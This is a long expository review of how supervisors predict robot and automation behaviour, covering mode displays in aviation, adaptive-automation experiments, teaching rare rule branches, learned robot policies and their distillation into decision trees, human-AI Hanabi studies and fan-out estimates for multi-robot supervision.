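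Robots with several levels of autonomy have the same problem. *I'm Not in the Mode to Help* (2020) develops signals, using more than one sense, that tell a user how autonomously a robot is currently operating, and tests them on people busy with a demanding task. It also describes plans to extend the work to teams of several people and several robots. Other designers should test their signals on busy people too, since even a tiny label is easy to notice when there is nothing else to look at.

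### When a change deserves an alert

Supervisors would soon learn to ignore alerts if every mode change triggered one. Suppose ten delivery robots each meet 50 obstacles a day. If the screen beeped whenever a robot started or stopped yielding, it would beep about 1,000 times a day, nearly always for something the supervisor already expected.

Vakil and Hansman suggest drawing attention to rare changes, because people know the frequent ones from experience. This is a good starting point, but a rare change may be harmless, so the designer can use the expected harm from a prediction test to find the changes that people get wrong and that matter. For the delivery robot, these are mainly the changes that happen when the battery is low and the cargo is urgent, or when the robot can find no way through. In the invented figures used earlier, each happens about five times a day across ten robots.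 The robots turn round about 41 times a day, and could signal this by changing the colour of their symbol without making a sound.

An alert should also come early enough for the supervisor to act. A warning at 20 percent charge, while the robot can still reach the laboratory, is more useful than one at 15 percent, when it has already parked.

If people ignore an alert, making it louder may be the wrong response. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues cite a robot study for the argument that explaining the conflict could work better than adding more warnings. A supervisor who reads "Battery too low to reach the laboratory" at least knows what the problem is.

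Some alerts become unnecessary if the system predicts the problem and avoids it. The delivery robot could check its charge before accepting the blood samples and leave them for another robot if it might not arrive. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues consider such prediction promising, especially in controlled places with few people, but think it is unlikely to replace mode displays entirely. Prediction is fairly difficult in a hospital corridor because people and beds move through it all day.

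### An experiment with a vertical display

Airliners have long had a moving map that shows their route from above. Vakil and Hansman built a side-view equivalent because pilots had so much trouble with the modes that control height. A green line showed the aircraft's predicted path. Green circles on it marked planned mode changes, and yellow ones marked changes the automation would make by itself. The upcoming modes appeared along the top, above the points where they would begin.

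They tested it on eight airline pilots in a simulator. A researcher flew the aircraft while the pilot watched and pressed a button to report anything wrong, which is close to a supervisor's job. The pilots also had to keep an unrelated pointer centred, because Vakil and Hansman had found that watching the displays with nothing else to do was unrealistically easy.

Each of the seven scenarios contained one problem. The table shows the average difference that the display made to when pilots reported it, measured in time or height:

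| Problem | With the display | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft can't climb as steeply as instructed and loses speed | 60.6 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Aircraft exceeds its speed limit in a steep descent | 40.3 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Radio beam for the landing slope fails | 17.2 seconds sooner | 80% |
| Wind makes the automation change its descent mode | 4.7 seconds sooner | Not significant |
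| Aircraft climbs suddenly, as in the Orly incident | 0.8 seconds later | Low |
| Aircraft fails to level off | 45.8 feet less deviation | Little significance |
| Researcher sets the wrong altitude | 117.1 feet more deviation | Little significance |

The display helped most when pilots could see a problem coming. In the two clearest cases, they often reported the problem before it happened and could say how far the aircraft would miss its target. The display made no reliable difference when pilots could already see the problem elsewhere. They noticed the sudden climb from the nose rising on their main display, and they watched the researcher set the wrong altitude.

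Eight pilots are too few to measure the size of these effects well. But if the display had no effect and the seven tests were independent, two or more would be significant at the 95 percent level only about 4 percent of the time, so the benefit in those two scenarios is probably real.

In the wind scenario, the display offered the same kind of prediction as in the two successful scenarios, but only one pilot seemed to use it. Vakil and Hansman suspect that the others had too little experience with that part of the automation. If so, a display can show a coming change clearly and still fail to help people who don't know what the change means.

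All eight pilots rated the display as at least somewhat valuable. Many also thought it was better than existing instruments for noticing errors in height, but the measurements did not confirm this. The pilots were volunteers and may have liked new technology.

### Explanations and handovers in the Army study

Showing more may also distract from the work. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested this on 24 US Army aviators. Each aviator did four computer tasks at once: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. Automation could take over any of them, but performed only about as well as a novice or slightly better.

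A model estimated each aviator's workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate was too high, the automation took over a task, and when it was too low, it gave one back. Vogl and colleagues varied two features:

- **The display.** The "opaque" version showed only a switch for each task. The "transparent" one added a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds for automating a task, and let aviators partly adjust how the system decided.
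- **The handover.** In the voluntary version, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided. In the forced version, the system changed the tasks by itself.

Every aviator completed a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations, in varying order. The experimenters also froze the screen at intervals and asked the aviators about the situation, using Endsley's method.

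Vogl and colleagues conclude that the extra panel increased workload and made aviators less aware of the situation. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default. But several of their published averages point the other way:

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
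| Comprehending the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light task (score) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

In the table, only comprehension favours the opaque display. The differences in projection, multitasking and the warning-light task are statistically significant and favour the transparent display, but the study's text says they favour the opaque one, so either the table or the text must contain an error. Until somebody resolves this, the study is poor evidence for hiding a robot's reasons from its supervisor. The panel also gave aviators some control over the automation, so even correcting the error would not isolate the effect of information.

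Aviators' ratings of their own workload, on two scales, and their questionnaire answers about trust did not differ significantly between the displays or between the handover methods. Transparency had no significant effect on the combined measure of trust, and the handover method had no significant effect on the combined measure of workload.

The clearer result was that comprehension was better with voluntary handovers on both displays. One of the questions asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which people will find easier to remember if they approved each change. The comprehension result supports having a robot ask before it changes mode, as long as the supervisor has time to answer. However, aviators were significantly worse at reporting immediate details, such as which lights were on, with voluntary handovers.

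When aviators had agreed to the handover, they also spent less of their looking time on the automated fuel task, about 13 percent compared with 26 percent when they had not agreed. Vogl and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-placed trust. It could equally mean that the aviators were supervising less, which would be a problem with automation that performed at a novice's level.

### Why practice leaves gaps

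Supervisors learn the common branches without any teaching, because they see them many times a day. Suppose a supervisor sees 50 events in a shift and one branch occurs once in 10,000 events. On average it will come up once in 200 shifts, or about once a year. The chance that a new supervisor doesn't see it in the first 60 shifts is

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

Every ordinary event strengthens supervisors' belief in a simpler version of the rule that omits the rare condition. More practice with ordinary events may therefore make supervisors more confident without better preparing them for the rare condition.

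Airlines use simulators to practise rare events such as engine failures. Vakil and Hansman recommend doing the same for modes that pilots seldom meet but that have serious consequences, perhaps using each pilot's flight records to choose them. A hospital could easily choose what each supervisor practises in the same way, since the robots' records would show which branches that supervisor has seen.

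### Written rules

The quickest way to teach a rare branch is to write it down. One sentence can cover an event that a supervisor might wait a year to see. A manual can also state an exact threshold, which people would struggle to work out by watching the robot.

Remembering and applying the rule is harder. In December 1995 a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, turned towards the wrong radio beacon and hit a mountain. The crew had apparently typed "R" and picked the first beacon on the list, which was near Bogotá. A later bulletin instructed crews to check a beacon's latitude and longitude whenever several shared a name. If that was impractical, as it might be during an approach like the one at Cali, they were to identify the beacon by its radio signal instead. These instructions were sensible but added work at one of the busiest moments of a flight.

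Vakil and Hansman observe that such bulletins often appear only after an accident. They also distinguish training people to operate a system from training them to understand it. Someone who has memorised the steps for ordinary situations may not be able to work out what to do in an unusual one. The delivery robot's manual should therefore give the reason with the rule: "The robot does not resume at low charge, because it could stop in a corridor and block it."

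### Choosing demonstrations

Demonstrations show people a rule being applied, and a teacher can choose them so that the rule's rare branches appear as often as its common ones. Narayan used a method that selects each demonstration for the wrong beliefs it rules out.

It assumes that the robot weighs costs and rewards, and that people try to infer those weights from its choices. If the robot takes one path when it could have taken another, then

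w · (μ_shown − μ_other) ≥ 0

Here μ counts what each path contains, such as steps and patches of mud, and w holds the value the robot gives to each. Suppose a step is worth −1 and a patch of mud −m. If the robot takes eight dry steps instead of six steps with one patch of mud, a viewer can infer that −8 ≥ −6 − m, so m is at least 2. If it crosses another patch to save four steps, m is at most 4. These two demonstrations narrow m to between 2 and 4, which no number of demonstrations on entirely dry ground could do.

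A computer can track many beliefs the learner might hold, give less weight to those that conflict with what the learner has seen, and look for the next demonstration that would correct a likely mistake. Narayan cites earlier studies by Lee and colleagues, who found that people predicted a robot better when the demonstrations gradually got harder and when people received feedback on practice questions. But people's understanding of more subtle behaviour seemed to stop improving beyond a certain point. Other researchers had found that telling people the numerical costs directly also worked badly for complicated robots.

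The principle of choosing examples that separate two beliefs still applies to the delivery robot, although this formula doesn't apply directly because the robot follows explicit conditions and doesn't weigh costs. A teacher could show two clips of the same corridor, one in which the bed moves after 19 seconds and one in which it moves after 21, when the robot has already turned round. The clips should also show the screen, so that supervisors learn to connect the display with the behaviour.

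### Learning from wrong examples

School pupils sometimes remember mathematics better when they have to explain and correct a wrong answer. Narayan tested whether the same would work for robots, using the package and skateboard robots described earlier. All 39 participants watched the same demonstrations and got feedback on the same practice layouts. The three groups differed only in how they practised:

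- The 14 people in the comparison group predicted the robot's path.
- The 13 in the self-explanation group predicted the path and explained their reasoning in writing.
- The 12 in the wrong-example group saw an incorrect path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one.

The wrong examples came from mistakes people commonly made in an earlier study. A designer could similarly take wrong examples from the mistakes supervisors make in a prediction test.

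Narayan scored the predictions in the two ways described earlier, and also asked people how much each exercise had helped and how taxing they found the learning. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures immediately afterwards, or on the prediction scores a day later. For the number of correct paths, the p-values were 0.53 on the first test and 0.87 on the second, so differences this large would be common even if the methods were equally good.

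The comparison group gave fewer correct answers on the second test than on the first, while both other groups gave more. Narayan hoped for this improvement in memory, but the groups' changes did not differ significantly either (p = 0.59). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group did not return for the second test. If the keenest learners came back, their keenness could explain part of the trend.

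In their written explanations, people who reasoned about trade-offs ("not worth the detour") generally predicted better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. However, the groups were tiny (only two people mainly copied), and good learners may simply be more likely to reason this way. Some participants wrote very little or wrote nonsense, so they did not really receive the teaching the study was meant to test.

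Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people in each group, and perhaps 40. The study also had no group that learned from written rules or from unguided practice, so it can't show whether demonstrations are better than a good manual. Until there is stronger evidence, a hospital might use written rules for exact thresholds, demonstrations for branches that are hard to picture, and wrong examples where a test has exposed a common mistake.

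### Can a display or a course replace a simpler robot?

Aviation has mostly relied on teaching pilots to deal with mode confusion. AeroSafety World described earlier remedies as mainly policies, procedures and training, used while airlines waited for new design standards and better cockpits. Vakil and Hansman attribute this approach to training and procedures being much quicker and cheaper to change than an aircraft. They consider redesign the most complete solution, but expect it mainly in new aircraft.

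Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, similarly blames economics for the lack of better cockpit interfaces. A redesign can require extra training, make approval harder and prevent pilots from using a shared licence for similar aircraft. He therefore proposes adding an "interpreter" display that shows in a simple graphic what the automation is doing and will do next, without changing the automation itself.

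These reasons apply less strongly to robots, because a maker can often change a robot's rules with a software update. But changing the rules makes the old training wrong, so a maker who changes them often will have to keep retraining people.

*Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) comes closest to a direct comparison. Three groups of airline pilots flew a complete flight in an MD-11 simulator. One group first took a course on the exact logic that controls the aircraft's height. Another took the same course and also flew with a new mode display, which described what the aircraft was doing instead of naming the control mode. The course improved pilots' performance, and adding the display improved it further.

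This suggests that a display can add to the benefit of good training. The experiment doesn't show whether the display would have worked without the course, because no group had the display alone. No group flew with simpler automation either, so we can't tell whether the display or the course could replace a redesign.

A display doesn't help while the supervisor is looking at another robot, and every extra item on it competes for attention throughout the shift. Training takes no screen space, but it can't replace information missing from the display. It also takes time from every new supervisor, and supervisors gradually forget rules that seldom apply. Simplifying the robot avoids these problems but may limit what it can do.

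Redesigning the old "resume" button is clearly the better choice, because splitting it has almost no downside and removes a dangerous surprise. The hospital would lose far more by deleting reroute mode, so an on-screen countdown and a short lesson may be better for that mode.

A robot maker could test this directly by combining two sets of rules (original and simplified), two screens (plain and detailed) and two kinds of preparation (basic instructions and a full course). It would randomly assign people to the eight combinations, ask everyone the same prediction questions while they also did a second task, and test them again a month later. The results would show whether people with the original rules, the detailed screen and the full course can predict the robot's behaviour as well as people with the simplified rules, the plain screen and basic instructions.

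## Robots whose behaviour is learned rather than written

The methods for counting, checking and simplifying a robot's modes assume that somebody wrote its rules, but many robots now learn some or all of their behaviour. Engineers train a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, until it turns sensor readings into useful actions. They may train it on recordings of people doing the task. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and a program adjusts its numbers to favour those that earn a high score. The result is a complete policy, with an action for every situation, but nobody can print out a list of the conditions that lead to each action.

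### Why counting modes fails

Suppose the hospital replaces the delivery robot's written rules with a trained network. Ten times a second, the network scores each possible action, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. Behind a bed, "wait" might score 0.51 and "turn round" 0.49. If a nurse's shadow changes those scores to 0.49 and 0.51, the robot turns round. The switch is as abrupt as it was under the old 20-second rule, but nobody chose where it happens, and it may depend on hundreds of sensor readings at once.

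Cyclomatic complexity doesn't reveal the switch. The program that runs a network multiplies and adds in the same order whatever numbers the training produced, so a trained network has the same complexity as a random one of equal size. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off, and each combination gives a different formula for the scores. Counting these combinations doesn't show how hard the robot is to predict either. Even 64 units allow up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion, but most never occur and many lead to the same action.

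In an early example of behaviour that changed abruptly, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player has to visit every part of a board while avoiding enemies (*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*). The network seemed skilful, sometimes heading towards an enemy and turning into a side street at the last moment. But its score collapsed when the researchers marked parts of the board as already visited, moved the player, or even removed the enemies. They concluded that the network had in effect memorised good actions for familiar situations. Someone who had watched it play ordinary games would have predicted its behaviour well until something unusual happened.

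Robots trained on more varied data are probably less brittle than that game player, but the robot arms in Sheidlower and colleagues' 2026 experiment still failed about a third of the time.

### How current robots combine learned and written parts

In some robots, a single network controls the whole task. Vision-language-action models, for example, turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Other robots follow rules written entirely by people. Much current work lies between these extremes, using a written workflow to decide which skill to use next, while the skills themselves may be learned.

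*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes humanoid robots that open doors and sort balls. A behaviour tree calls actions such as walking or moving an arm, and operators can edit the tree while the system runs. One type of action plays back a motion learned through reinforcement learning. Calvert also tried to integrate vision-language-action models. The paper lists predictability among the desirable characteristics of such a system.

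An AI may also produce the written part. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote programs for simulated robot arms. Each program was a graph of skills, with arrows showing the order in which to use them. The agents revised their programs after seeing what went wrong. With one setting of Claude Opus 5, average success on five tasks rose from 41 to 81 percent after two rounds of revision, compared with 82 percent for programs written by people. A designer can draw a mode diagram from such a program, but the next revision may make the diagram out of date.

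What a supervisor can predict depends on which parts are learned:

| Design | What a supervisor can predict | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| One network for the whole task | What the robot usually does in familiar situations | Where its behaviour switches, and what it does in unfamiliar situations |
| Written workflow with learned skills | Which skill comes next after a success or a failure | How the skill moves the robot, how long it takes and whether it will work |
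| Workflow that an AI agent writes and revises | The order of skills in the current version | Which rules will survive the next revision |

A hand-written transition between modes can still depend on a learned condition. Calvert's system, for example, has a type of condition that relies on a large language model. If the delivery robot follows the rule "if the path is clear, deliver" but uses a neural network to determine whether the path is clear, a supervisor who knows the rule can still be surprised by what the robot does. Designers should therefore mark learned conditions on the mode diagram as well as learned skills.

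### Turning a network into a decision tree

One remedy is to distil the network, which means training a simpler model to copy it. This is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Engineers run the network many times, record each situation and the resulting action, and fit a tree to these pairs. They can then prune branches that make little difference. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares 15 kinds of simpler model, including trees, linear formulas and small networks.

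Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks for a range of standard simulated tasks. They allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves, the end points where it names an action. These are some of the average scores, where higher is better:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft with continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
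| Running with a two-legged "half cheetah" | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees nearly matched the networks on simple tasks but lost about half of the score on the walking task, the one closest to a real robot. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few for that task. Yet a supervisor who can follow a single decision in a balanced tree of that size with ten tests would still have to learn 1,024 rules to know the whole policy, which is far too many.

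Pruning helps, though unevenly. For the spacecraft, a tree with 32 leaves scored about 78 percent as high as the network, while one with 126 leaves scored only 62 percent as high. The scores varied so much between attempts that small differences between trees mean little. Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves to estimate how understandable a tree is, and they call for user studies to check this.

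It matters whether the robot then runs the tree or keeps running the network. If it runs the tree, the tree is the real policy, and its designer can analyse it like any set of written rules. If the robot still runs the network, the tree is only an approximate description. Suppose that the two agree on 99 percent of decisions, that disagreements are independent, and that the robot makes ten decisions a second. The chance that they agree throughout a 20-second manoeuvre is

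0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Many disagreements would be harmless, such as a slightly different speed, but one could be over whether to turn round. Errors can also build up if the tree is in control, because a small mistake leads to a situation that the network never reached in the recordings. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by using a method that also collects situations the tree reaches and trains on them.

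A tree is readable only if its tests are. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, distilled networks that play Atari games from the images on the screen. Their method first compresses each set of images into 16 numbers, which have no everyday names like "distance to the bed". They used a large language model to put the resulting policies into words, which could introduce mistakes. They also showed people game situations together with the distilled policy and asked which action the agent would take. This tests whether people can follow a policy that is in front of them, but a supervisor would have to remember it or find time to look it up.

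When no readable tree exists, a designer can search recordings of the robot. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool that lets people specify a behaviour, such as a car changing lanes while following another car, and shows them matching clips. People with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faulty behaviour with this tool than with a fixed set of clips. The hospital could similarly collect every clip in which the robot turned round early and use them in training or a prediction test, but recordings only include switches that have already happened.

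### How many rules people can follow

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how different kinds of complexity affect people's use of rules. They invented aliens with food preferences or illnesses so that participants couldn't rely on existing knowledge. Participants saw a list of rules and some facts about an alien, then answered three kinds of question: what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether changing one fact would change the answer.

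Of the 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and met the other requirements. Lage and colleagues varied the length of the list from two to ten lines and the number of newly defined concepts from one to five. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no significant difference.

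None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. People could keep the rules in view and were told to put accuracy ahead of speed, so the difficulty made them slower instead. Excluding people who failed the practice questions also raised the measured overall accuracy. An extra 24 seconds would be too long for a supervisor who has only 12 seconds to work out whether a robot will turn round.

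People were slower and less accurate when they had to say whether changing one fact would change the answer. This kind of question matters most with a learned policy, because supervisors need to know which small differences make the robot switch behaviour. A prediction test should therefore include pairs of nearly identical scenes.

People were also slower when a group of conditions had its own name than when the rules spelled it out each time. This seems to conflict with Vakil and Hansman's decision to count a repeated group only once. But the participants had only just learned these names, whereas a supervisor would use a term like "park trigger" every day. The experiment shows that new terms slow people down at first, but it can't show whether they save time later.

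The format of the rules matters too, although the evidence is mixed. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes a study in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than a chain of "if, otherwise if" rules. Lage and colleagues cite one study that favoured tables over other formats and another in which people preferred trees to tables.

A larger set of experiments shows that revealing a model's workings can have drawbacks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and only some people saw its formula. All versions gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference in people's answers came from how the model was presented.

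People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. This is the best evidence here that a short policy is easier to predict and that showing a long one in full can make people worse at predicting it.

People who could see the formula also corrected a large mistake less than people who could not. The model gave bathrooms a large weight, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. In a later experiment, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared when people saw an on-screen note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted them from the apartment itself.

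The same distraction could occur on a robot supervisor's screen, although supervising a robot differs from estimating prices. The screen could show only the rule the robot is following, rather than the whole tree, and flag situations that were rare in the robot's training.

### Training for simpler behaviour

Engineers can also try to train a network to behave more regularly. More varied training seems to help. Druce and colleagues trained two kinds of learning program on 10,000 versions of a simple game and tested them on new versions. One handled about 90 percent of these and the other about 80 percent, so the choice of training method also matters. However, the researchers measured the programs' success, not whether people could predict their actions.

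Learned behaviour must be useful as well as simple. One of Qian and colleagues' agents for the game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in every situation they recorded. Anyone could predict it, but a delivery robot that behaved like this would be useless.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried to train for the combined result of a person and an AI. In their model, the person either accepts the AI's recommendation or does the task alone, which costs time. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs β, and doing the task costs λ. If the person would be right with probability a, it pays to accept whenever the AI's confidence is at least

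c = a − λ/(1 + β)

The threshold is 0.75 for a person who is always right, when λ = 0.5 and β = 1. An AI can therefore give up accuracy on cases below the threshold, which the person will handle anyway, and improve on the others.

They tried this on six datasets with two kinds of classifier, making 12 comparisons. The expected payoff, calculated from the AI's own confidence, rose in ten of them, but the payoff from the actual decisions fell in nine, including all eight that used real-world data. In the credit-risk and reoffending datasets, both payoffs ended up at about 0.5, which is what a person who makes no mistakes earns by doing every task alone. The training had apparently made the AI so unsure that nobody would use it. The users were simulated and perfectly rational, so the work shows that the idea is possible in principle but not that it helps people.

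### The Hanabi experiments

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and may give only a few kinds of hint. Players have to work out why their partner did something, so the game is a useful test of whether people understand an AI. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two AI partners. SmartBot followed written rules, while Other-Play had learned by reinforcement learning, using a method designed to help it work with unfamiliar partners.

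The scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but people strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more and felt they understood it better. Three people reached 24 points out of 25 with Other-Play, and all three still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 57 points in total with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot.

Experienced players disliked Other-Play most, while beginners rated the two partners similarly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. For instance, some versions of Other-Play use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card", a convention that a person could learn, but probably not in three games.

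The experiment is often relevant to arguments for written rules, but it compared only one learned agent with one rule-based agent. It also measured predictability by which partner people said was more reliable, without having them predict any moves.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 241 people each played with two of eight agents. Other-Play again received low ratings, but agents trained by a method called off-belief learning received some of the highest, above the rule-based agents. The simplest of these off-belief agents acts only on the information in the game and doesn't rely on private conventions. Other-Play's low ratings may therefore have had more to do with its conventions than with learning itself.

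People gave higher ratings to agents whose actions were more varied, which seems to count against predictability. But this measure, the entropy of an agent's actions, ignores the situations in which it takes them. A supervisor cares about the uncertainty that remains after seeing the situation:

H(action | what the supervisor can see)

The original delivery robot's actions are varied (it drives, waits, turns round and parks), but someone who knows its rules and has a good screen could still predict nearly all of them. The researchers warn that people may want a much more repetitive partner in other work, such as manufacturing.

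Moves that looked irrational did particular harm. Players could press a button when a move seemed questionable, and of the presses made after the AI played a card, 43 percent were for a card that the information available to the AI showed was unplayable. So removing obviously bad actions might improve people's opinion of a robot more than raising its average score would. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) also had 94 people play Hanabi with human, rule-based and learned partners, but used the games to validate questionnaires about teamwork. A different kind of experiment is needed to test whether people can predict a learned partner's next move better than a rule-based one's.

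### An AI that failed on purpose

Druce and colleagues came closer to this question in their main study, part of a DARPA programme on explainable AI. People defended a base in the video game StarCraft II and could hand control of some of their soldiers to a learned AI. The researchers deliberately made the AI fail in about a third of the attacks. For example, it would stop fighting and walk towards the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

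People's first explanations were often wrong. Some thought the AI was "scared of the big enemies". Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no person would fail in that way. The researchers then showed them replays with the factors behind each of the AI's actions. After this, people had a better understanding of when the AI would fail, made better choices about when to use it and scored higher. Some even positioned their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the area where the AI would fail. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

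Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent but less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more complex and capable one. Their study did not test this, because it compared people's performance before and after explanations, not AIs that differed in complexity and capability. If anything, the result shows that people can work with an AI that has odd weaknesses once they understand those weaknesses.

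The suggestion has some informal support. The researchers abandoned an earlier version of the game because they could not explain a sufficiently capable AI to a beginner in about an hour. The failures in the final study were also unusually easy to explain, because each followed a short rule that the researchers had added. A network's natural failures may not follow any such rule. In Bansal and colleagues' earlier assembly-line game, people learned sharp error boundaries but struggled when errors were scattered.

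### Keeping the learned part inside written modes

A designer can also leave the network as it is and limit what it controls. The delivery robot could keep its four written modes and use a learned skill only for steering in the deliver and reroute modes. Written limits would hold its speed to walking pace, keep it inside the corridor and limit each attempt to reroute to 60 seconds. If the attempt had not succeeded by then, the robot would park and alert the supervisor.

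The supervisor still couldn't predict the robot's exact path, but would know that within a minute it would either be delivering again or be parked. Counting also becomes possible again for the outer layer. The time limit adds a third way for reroute to end in park, so its score rises from 6 to

V = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8

The higher score covers everything the network might do, because every possibility leads to one of the written exits. A model checker can analyse this design too, without predicting when the network will report that the path is clear. It can allow for the report at any moment, right or wrong, and search for sequences in which this would cause harm.

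The robot should also report the result of each skill. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm missed when it tried to hang up a wrench because it had misjudged the position of the wrench's ring several steps earlier. When the coding agent received only the final result of each attempt, it kept changing the final reach, and the success rate on new trials was 7 percent. With a report on every skill, the success rate was 90 percent. The detailed reports did not help on every task, and people may use them differently, but a supervisor who sees only the final miss could easily try to correct the wrong step too.

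The limits can rule out useful behaviour. Without them, a network might have found a way past the bed in 70 seconds, or learned to squeeze through a gap that the written rules forbid. The evidence for this remedy also comes mainly from engineering. Calvert's three hypotheses, for example, concern how fast the robots work and how quickly people can create and adapt their behaviours. A study of supervisors is needed to test whether the written modes make such a robot easier to predict. The remedy is still probably the safest to try first, because it guarantees some limits on the robot's behaviour even if nobody understands the network.

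### Might capable robots need less supervision?

The best argument against all this effort is that a sufficiently capable robot seldom needs help, so it matters less whether anyone can predict it. Invented figures show that this can be true:

| Per 10,000 events | Written rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that need a supervisor | 100 | 20 |
| Share the supervisor anticipates | 80% | 30% |
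| Failures the supervisor misses | 20 | 14 |

The learned robot is much harder to predict but leaves fewer failures uncaught. Even a supervisor who anticipated none of its failures would miss only 20, the same as with the written rules. In general, if f is the failure rate and p the share that the supervisor anticipates, the learned robot does better when

f_learned × (1 − p_learned) < f_written × (1 − p_written)

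This assumes that all failures are equally harmful. If the learned robot's failures did twice as much damage, because they were stranger or because the supervisor noticed them later, its 14 missed failures would count as 28. Wickens also found that people tend to monitor highly automated systems less closely, so p_learned may fall as the robot improves. Supervision still helped in the search-and-rescue trials, where teams with an active operator found more objects.

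An experiment with four robots could settle much of this by separating capability from predictability. Two robots would be more capable than the other two, and each pair would have one regular and one irregular robot. Researchers would assign supervisors at random, give everyone the same screen and training, and measure the total harm, including failures that nobody caught, and how well supervisors predicted their robot's behaviour. If the capable but irregular robot caused less harm than the less capable but regular one, that would count against Druce and colleagues' suggestion, at least for that task.

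Real use would provide better evidence about rare failures, but it would take time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual 95 percent standard, each robot design needs about

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

events, where p₁ and p₂ are now the rates of missed failures. For 14 and 20 per 10,000, that is about 74,000 events each. Ten delivery robots that each meet 50 obstacles a day would need about five months to produce them, and longer if failures come in clusters. Researchers could get an answer sooner in a simulator by making failures more common, but supervisors would then probably watch more closely than they do on an ordinary shift.

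## Deciding whether the robot may go into service

Whoever approves a robot usually has to decide before anyone has seen its rare failures. A hospital, for example, won't run ten robots in its corridors for five months before deciding whether to allow them there. But the approver can settle in advance how many robots one person may supervise, what to test again after a software update, and which legal requirements apply.

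### Neglect time and fan-out

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can manage. It needs two measurements, both of which can come from tests with a single robot. Neglect time is how long, on average, a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs, on average, to get it working well again. The estimate, called fan-out, is

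fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose that on a crowded morning a delivery robot works acceptably for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. While it works, the supervisor can help four other robots for 2 minutes each, making five robots in total (8/2 + 1 = 5).

Now suppose the screen shows only "park", and the supervisor spends an extra minute working out why the robot has parked. Each interaction takes 3 minutes, and the estimate falls to 8/3 + 1, or about 3.7, so one person can manage only three robots. To get back to five without improving the screen, the designer would have to make the robot work unattended for 12 minutes instead of 8. Improving the label is probably much easier.

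A robot's performance can keep falling after the supervisor turns to it, because the supervisor first has to understand the robot's situation. Crandall and colleagues included this delay in their model as a switching cost.

Neglect time also depends on what the hospital considers acceptable. A robot's neglect time is longer if it may stand still for five minutes than if it may do so for only one. Crandall and colleagues expect neglect time to be shorter in cluttered places with many possible paths, so a measurement from an empty corridor at night would be misleading.

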